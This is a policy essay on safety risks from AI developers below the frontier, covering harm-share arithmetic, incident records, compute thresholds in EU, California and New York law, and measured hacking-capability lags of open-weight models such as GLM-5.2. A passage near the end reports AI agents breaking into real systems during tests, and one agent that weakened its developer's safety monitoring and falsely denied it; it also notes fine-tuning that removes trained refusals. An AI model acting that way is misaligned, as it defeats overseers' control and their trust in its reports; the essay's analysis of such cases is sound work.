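# Safety risks from AI developers below the frontier

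## Below-frontier developers and how their share of the risk is counted

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models, which people in the field call the frontier. Far more organisations train weaker models, adapt models that others have trained, or sell products built on someone else's model.

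Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies do it, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that voluntary safety frameworks and many regulations developed around those companies. But the public mostly encounters AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other firms that deploy it without having built it, as Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, noted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Rules for frontier developers could therefore miss most of the harm or very little of it, depending on how much everyone else causes.

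A frontier developer is a company whose models are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A below-frontier developer is any other organisation, of any size, that trains, modifies or builds products on AI models. These developers form a long tail. Most are small, but the tail also includes Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. It had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to figures used in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

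Four kinds of developer make up most of the tail below the frontier, including close followers and makers of consumer apps. Close followers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, train general-purpose models that are somewhat behind the best and publish them for anyone to download. A close follower's capability lag is the time it takes to match a given ability after the frontier reaches it. Makers of consumer apps, such as Character.AI, sell companionship, images or entertainment directly to the public.

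Specialist vendors sell AI tools to institutions, such as a triage assistant for a hospital or a loan-scoring tool for a bank. The danger of these tools depends heavily on what they are used for. The forum essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* notes that a bank that wraps a general model in a loan-scoring tool has built a high-risk system under EU law, even if the model is modest.

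The remaining group modifies or hosts other people's models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model, by fine-tuning it (a short round of further training) or by adding tools and software around it. The term covers individuals as well as large corporations. Further training produces a derivative model. A host may run a published model unchanged on its own servers for paying customers.

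These kinds of developer often overlap. For example, an app maker can rent a fine-tuned copy of a close follower's model from a hosting company, in which case three or four organisations have helped produce a single harmful reply.

### Training compute, open weights and safeguards

A model contains numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them, which training adjusts step by step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 operations.

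*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) sets out the practical reasons regulators like to use the number of operations it takes to train a model. Large training runs are expensive, so few companies fall under the rules. Regulators can also use the count to roughly forecast a model's ability before anyone has tested it, and the training happens in big, visible data centres. Several laws therefore apply only above a set number of operations.

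The forecast gets worse with time. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13. At that rate, a developer two years from now could reproduce today's ability with about a seventh of the compute. Using more compute when a model runs also narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on its answers. They also describe a Qwen model with only four billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini once it could combine many attempts at a problem. Benchmarks like these cover less than general ability, and extra compute at run time helps only up to a point, but measures of training compute don't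 include these gains at all.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Publishing one is nearly irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies from other people's machines.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are behaviors trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to acquire a chemical weapon. Others run on the developer's servers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: filters screen requests and replies as they pass, slower classifiers re-examine flagged conversations, and further monitors check stored logs. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, and Williams and colleagues warn that a downstream developer can override those by further training. They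 also cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues on fine-tuning that weakens safety without the user intending it. Whoever hosts an open-weight model then decides whether to put filters back.

### The share of harm as arithmetic

Deployed risk is the expected harm from AI systems in use. It equals the amount of use times the number of harmful failures per use times the average severity of a failure. "Failure" has to include cases where a system did what a malicious user asked.

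Suppose the tail accounts for a share s of all use, leaving 1 − s for the frontier. Suppose tail systems fail k times as often per use, and a frontier failure is on average m times as severe as a tail failure. Setting the frontier's failure rate and the tail's severity both to 1, the tail's harm is s × k and the frontier's is (1 − s) × m. The tail's share of the total is then

sk / (sk + (1 − s)m)

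Nobody has measured all three inputs, so the values below are purely illustrative.

| Tail's share of use (s) | Tail's failure rate relative to frontier (k) | Frontier severity relative to tail (m) | Tail's share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 30% | 9 | 1 | 79% |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 28% |
| 30% | 9 | 100 | 4% |

If below-frontier developers account for a tenth of all AI use and their systems fail nine times as often per use as frontier systems, they cause half of all harm when failures are equally harmful. Their share falls to about 9% if frontier failures are ten times as harmful as theirs.

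The formula is easier to read as odds. The tail's harm divided by the frontier's equals s/(1 − s) times k/m, so k and m matter only through their ratio. For example, a tail that fails nine times as often as the frontier, with failures a ninth as bad, is just as dangerous per use. The tail causes more than half the harm when k/m exceeds (1 − s)/s, which is 9 when s is 10% and about 2.3 when s is 30%.

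The share of use is probably the easiest input to estimate, and researchers have measured it in some markets, such as open-weight models inside American companies. Raising it from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by less than four, whereas informed people could disagree about m by a factor of a thousand.

Both s and k need to be measured per the same unit of use, which might be a message, a user-month or a day-long task by an AI agent. Any of these gives the same answer, because the amount of use cancels out. Taking s from user numbers and k from a test of failures per message gives a meaningless result.

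### Frequent harms and rare ones

An average severity can describe very different situations. One group of developers might cause 1,000 harms a year at $1 million each, while another causes none in a normal year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, so the formula assigns them equal shares of the risk.

The steady harms, however, show up within months, so regulators, insurers and courts can learn from them. The disaster has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade, so anyone who estimated m from ten years of records would most likely conclude that the second group was harmless. A rule that halved the chance of disaster might never produce visible evidence that it worked, whereas such evidence could appear quickly for a rule that halved the steady harms.

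For rare events, the main alternative to records is judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. These two levels differ by a factor of at least 1,000 in money and 10,000 in deaths.

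Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. It put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These estimates should be discounted heavily, because the panellists were specialists in AI risk and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme events than practised forecasters do. But even if the probabilities were a tenth as high, catastrophes would still account for most of the total expected harm.

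Everyday harms can score low on a severity scale and still worry people. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the panelists picked their top three concerns.

Developers below the frontier account for some of the catastrophic risk, even though the newest abilities appear at the frontier first. Once a close follower's open-weight model is good enough, an attacker can use it for a cyberattack without any company monitoring the conversation. A shorter capability lag makes m smaller.

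### What incident records can measure

The main public sources on harms that have already happened are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They depend largely on news coverage. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they contain only what people have publicly reported or voluntarily submitted.

There is no settled unit for counting AI incidents. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database includes near misses, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people or separate deployments. This problem matters for below-frontier developers because a flawed open-weight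 model used in a thousand small products might produce one entry, a thousand, or none.

Incident counts also combine three things: how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. Mengesha and colleagues separate these for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. Using OpenAI's published figures, web traffic and user numbers, they estimated that such conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. By their estimate, conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew about 1.7 times, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

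Mengesha and colleagues give this estimate medium confidence. It is less useful for studying the tail because no other large provider had published comparable data, so they assumed that users and chatbots everywhere behaved as they did on ChatGPT, which amounts to setting k to 1. The calculation shows how to turn counts into rates, but since it assumes that smaller companion apps don't fail more often, it can't be used to test whether they do.

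Press coverage can inflate incident records when AI is in the news and shrink them as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) holds that underreporting is by far the stronger effect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, suggests that the records undercount slow harms such as emotional dependence because these seldom produce a datable event. Mandatory reporting does little to fill the gap because the requirements in California and New York cover only a handful of frontier developers.

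Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent breakdown by company in *Whose Risks Count?*. They merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, used AI models to code each one, and checked a sample by hand. They wanted to compare incidents with the risks companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so their closest analysis covers 1,901 incidents at companies that file with the SEC. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of those.

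That 76% is a poor measure of the frontier's share. Tesla's incidents include many crashes involving driver assistance, which has little to do with general-purpose models. One of Alphabet's incidents is a change to search rankings that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. The sample also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they are private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

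The 6,771 incidents without an SEC-registered company don't measure below-frontier developers' share of incidents either, because they include OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok along with small developers and cases where nobody knows whose system was involved. Deliberate misuse accounts for 3,828 of all 9,001 incidents (43%), and the records for 1,706 of those 3,828 name no company that provided or deployed the system. An earlier attempt, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), had similar trouble, linking only 320 of 1,130 entries to a list of 47 AI vendors.

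Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A cloned voice on a phone call doesn't identify the developer whose model produced it, and if the caller ran a downloaded model at home, no company has a log of its use. Counts of incidents with a named developer therefore probably understate the share from below-frontier developers, though nobody can say by how much. Some of the scams with no named developer surely used frontier products too.

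### Whom the experts hold responsible

The Delphi panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Responsibility combined an actor's duty to address the risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks, with agreement especially common on system safety and malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 to 3, despite being among the most exposed.

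Saeri and colleagues argue that a fix inside a model can reduce harm in many products at once, while deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* disagrees, calling it a "factory-gate fallacy" to treat safety as finished where the model is made, since many failures arise only once a system has real data and permissions. Saeri and colleagues' argument is a strong case for frontier rules where products run on a frontier company's servers, but it does not apply to an app built on a close follower's downloaded weights, which a frontier company's fix never reaches.

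The survey category also extends beyond frontier developers, because the experts read a definition covering any entity that creates general-purpose foundation models. It includes both DeepSeek and OpenAI. Saeri and colleagues write "frontier AI developers" in their conclusion, but the ratings do not support that narrower reading. The scores also combine duty and ability with causation, so they do not estimate how much of the harm each actor causes.

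Experts disagreed more about the actors in between, and the written comments give some idea why. On toxic content, one expert singled out specialised developers because they choose the training data and filters that most directly determine what a model produces. On discrimination, another pointed to cloud companies because many small developers just switch on the platform's built-in bias detection and trust it to work.

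## Laws that apply only above a size threshold

The European Union, California and New York have all passed AI safety laws whose strictest duties apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. Few developers below the frontier come near the American threshold, so most are subject only to any requirements these laws place on smaller models.

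### Who the three laws cover

Some rules in the EU AI Act depend on what a system is used for, as with the bank's loan-scoring tool. Others apply to general-purpose models whatever their use, and these rules come in two tiers.

The lower tier covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. As a rough guide, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these rules do not require anyone to test whether the model is dangerous.

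Open-weight developers have even fewer obligations. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies, but it must still have the copyright policy and the training summary.

This exemption ends at 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these duties apply unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

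A code of practice explains how to comply. It calls for independent outside evaluators and recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

Most makers of derivative models have no such duties of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

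California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

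The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote mentions only large developers. A start-up with little revenue that managed to train a model with 10^26 operations would have to report incidents, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and faster reporting. The reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety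 Registration Portal* (2026) notes that Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Time limit for incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | All general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Models above 10^25 operations | Also evaluation, risk reduction and security | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Same |
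| California SB 53 | Developers of models at 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Reports on new models; for large developers, a binding safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same two lines as California | Similar, plus registration for large developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

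The two state laws also define the risks they cover narrowly. New York defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. A chatbot encouraging one user to attempt suicide, or a scam that uses a cloned voice to empty one pensioner's account, would normally fall outside that definition, even if a frontier company's model caused the harm. Removing the compute threshold while keeping these definitions would therefore do little about everyday harm.

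Congress could override both state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also displace state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. New York has continued preparing to enforce its law.

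### Applying the thresholds to GLM-5

GLM-5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, and later versions of it test only months behind the frontier. It has 744 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion of them, its active parameters, to process any one fragment of text. Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training run took

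6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 7% of the American threshold and 68% of the European one. The estimate uses only active parameters because the idle ones do almost no arithmetic. Using all 744 billion parameters would give 1.3 × 10^26, which would wrongly put the model over every threshold.

On this estimate, GLM-5 is outside both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In the EU it belongs in the lower tier, and the open-source exemption should remove most of that tier's requirements because Z.ai published the model under a permissive licence. Z.ai would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

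The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages, when developers use trial and error to improve skills such as coding, as well as failed runs, the extra arithmetic for handling long documents, and any computation spent on generating synthetic training data. The EU Act's recitals count fine-tuning and synthetic data towards the total. California's law counts later training, including any that a developer does on an earlier model, but its definition does not mention synthetic data.

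These omissions could matter in Europe. GLM-5 would cross the EU threshold if later training added 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 46% of the pretraining compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers in mid-2025 thought later training took 10% to 20% of a model's total compute. At 20%, GLM-5's total would be about 8.6 × 10^24, still just under the threshold. But that share has probably grown since, and only Z.ai knows the real number. The uncertainty doesn't matter in the American states, where the threshold is almost fifteen times the pretraining estimate.

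### Frontier models can fall below the line too

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in abilities, though Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

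This is a bigger problem for the American laws than GLM-5 is, because SB 53 was certainly meant to cover the best models in the world, but was not designed to cover a Chinese company some months behind. Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line. But it has to report only critical incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", in the wording that Kodama and Chen quote. On a plain reading, Anthropic would not have to report an incident that involved only a Claude model below the line, however capable the model was, though it might well do so anyway.

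The European threshold is a tenth as high and probably still covers most of these models. The margin by which they exceed it will shrink if training keeps getting more efficient.

### The case for aiming at the frontier

The main argument for frontier rules is that new dangers appear at the frontier first. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The conditions favoured the attacker: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done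 so only in April.

A developer eight months behind the frontier would now be roughly where Mythos Preview was in April. Its model couldn't yet give attackers the capabilities Astra has, so strict rules for OpenAI address the larger danger for now. This argument holds only as long as the capability lag lasts. If a close follower matches Astra next summer and publishes the weights, rules on OpenAI's servers will no longer keep those capabilities from attackers. Frontier rules might still be worth having for the months they gain, particularly if software companies and hospitals use that time to fix their systems.

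Frontier companies have also had serious accidents. In August Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models entered other companies' systems during training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the targets were real. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and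 that the government did not learn of it until September.

Rules for products would do little about a model that escapes during a test, because the model is not yet a product and has no customers. Somebody has to supervise what happens inside the company. SB 53 makes a modest attempt at this by requiring summaries of risk from internal use.

It is less clear that the state laws would have forced these companies to report what happened. California's list of critical incidents covers deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophic risks that materialise, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and nobody appears to have been hurt, so those break-ins probably don't qualify. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026)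 describes an episode more likely to qualify, in which one agent weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The public knows about most of these cases because companies chose to disclose them.

A few companies are also much easier to supervise than many. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. They point out that the government has little technical expertise to spare. A team of thirty capable inspectors could get to know ten companies well, but could not keep up with ten thousand app makers.

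Complying also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue, since much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. If a safety framework and the staff to run it cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance. A company with $5 million would spend 40%, and would probably close or ignore the law. This is a good reason not to impose frontier duties on every smaller developer, but a much weaker reason to require nothing of them, because some useful measures, such as keeping a host's filters switched on, cost far less than a full safety programme.

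### Whether to regulate models or companies

Before SB 53, California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

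Ball and Ramakrishnan use the months after the veto to show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. OpenAI's next major model, o1, gained its ability mostly from trial-and-error training and from spending longer on each question, not from a huge pretraining run. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly would not have met SB 1047's definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations, a number the bill's supporters chose as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

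Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that failed. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each question, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to arrange their accounts to stay just under the threshold.

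A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As budgets grow, more ordinary models will pass 10^26, and regulators could end up spending their time on inefficient models that are well behind the frontier and not dangerous. A dangerous new model could still fall below the threshold if it was trained efficiently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, exceeds a set amount, and cover all the company's activities, including how it guards secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. This would fix the problem Kaplan's disclosure exposes, since Anthropic would remain covered however cheaply it trained its next model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly take this approach by including a revenue threshold, but it matters only for companies that have already crossed the compute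 threshold.

A trigger based on a company's research spending would do less to cover small developers, because one that fine-tunes a downloaded model into a hacking tool spends almost nothing on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this limit. Their proposal concerns the new risks from the most advanced systems, and they leave room for other laws on fraud, child sexual abuse material and narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

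*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, reached a different view. It advised against general thresholds based on a developer's size and called training compute the most attractive cost-based measure. But it recommended combining compute with other information for most purposes, and described thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's observed effects after release as promising. Those thresholds would come much closer to measuring the risk from deployed models, but they are harder to use because the law has to apply before anyone can know the effects.

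Compute seems most useful as an easy first filter, but it is a poor reason to ignore models below the threshold, especially ones as close to it as GLM-5.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics of the large companies suspect commercial motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American labs are warning of danger while cheaper Chinese open-weight models are reducing their commercial advantage. Rules that made open models harder to release or use would protect the labs' prices.

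The charge that safety rules protect incumbents fits some proposals much better than others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put costs on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and almost none on their cheaper rivals, so they are poorly suited to protecting incumbents. A licensing scheme for all open-weight models would be far more suspicious. A company can also profit from a rule that reduces risk, so its motive is more a reason to get evidence from someone other than the labs, such as the UK institute, than to reject the rule.

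In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that frontier labs carry out mandatory risk assessments, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

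The duties would fall on Anthropic itself, so the capture argument works only if they would also burden any newcomer that reached the frontier. They might, depending on how a law defined a frontier lab. The waiting period could also shrink the capability lag, if American labs wait up to three months for each new generation and developers a few months behind them don't. Frontier rules would then contain a new danger for less time. Amodei's plan would therefore work better with an agreement that included the close followers.

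### Federal testing and the exemption for open weights

The federal government has focused even more narrowly on frontier models than the states have. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the administration told leading companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

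Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported the same day that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government for testing, and that this testing would be voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to. People familiar with the plan warned that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant.

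Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model if testers find a problem a week after release. This counts against the exemption, though a defender could point out that open models were still weaker. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that they did not yet match the abilities of the top American systems, and Xinhua reported that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped.

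The administration may have reached a similar conclusion. Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described reports that the administration was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the testing after all. Outsiders could not easily check what came of this because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

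The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes instead that any lab claiming protection from antitrust law should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The large American labs want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The releases would let small developers build on tested American models instead of Chinese ones that independent testers have found easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

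This is one of the few proposals that would use the frontier companies' resources to improve what developers below the frontier build on. It would also release more capable weights, so the evaluators would need to fine-tune away the trained refusals, as users could, and then judge whether the resulting model was safe to publish.

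## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: a developer months behind the frontier

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5, is a close follower whose newer models have come within months of the best American ones at hacking. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. Investors valued it at about $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion by mid-July. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which the heavier American duties begin.

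Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SemiAnalysis (2026) lists the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### How the UK institute measured the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag in July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the closed models that score about the same, and counts the months between their release dates.

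The test included 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

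AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat, in April. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at all four difficulty levels. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025.

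AISI is less confident in the network result than in the task results, partly because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking.

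The estimate may also not hold for newer models, because the models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. A developer that matched February's models in June would not necessarily match April's models in August, and AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open models would make the same jump.

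Open models were much cheaper, too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was wider still for V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek that matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but was well behind it on the network. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the same money would buy about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the real cost depends on who runs the model.

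### What the American assessment found

CAISI reached a similar estimate with different tests. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The main hacking test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI switched off the American companies' external filters for these ability tests so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

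| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
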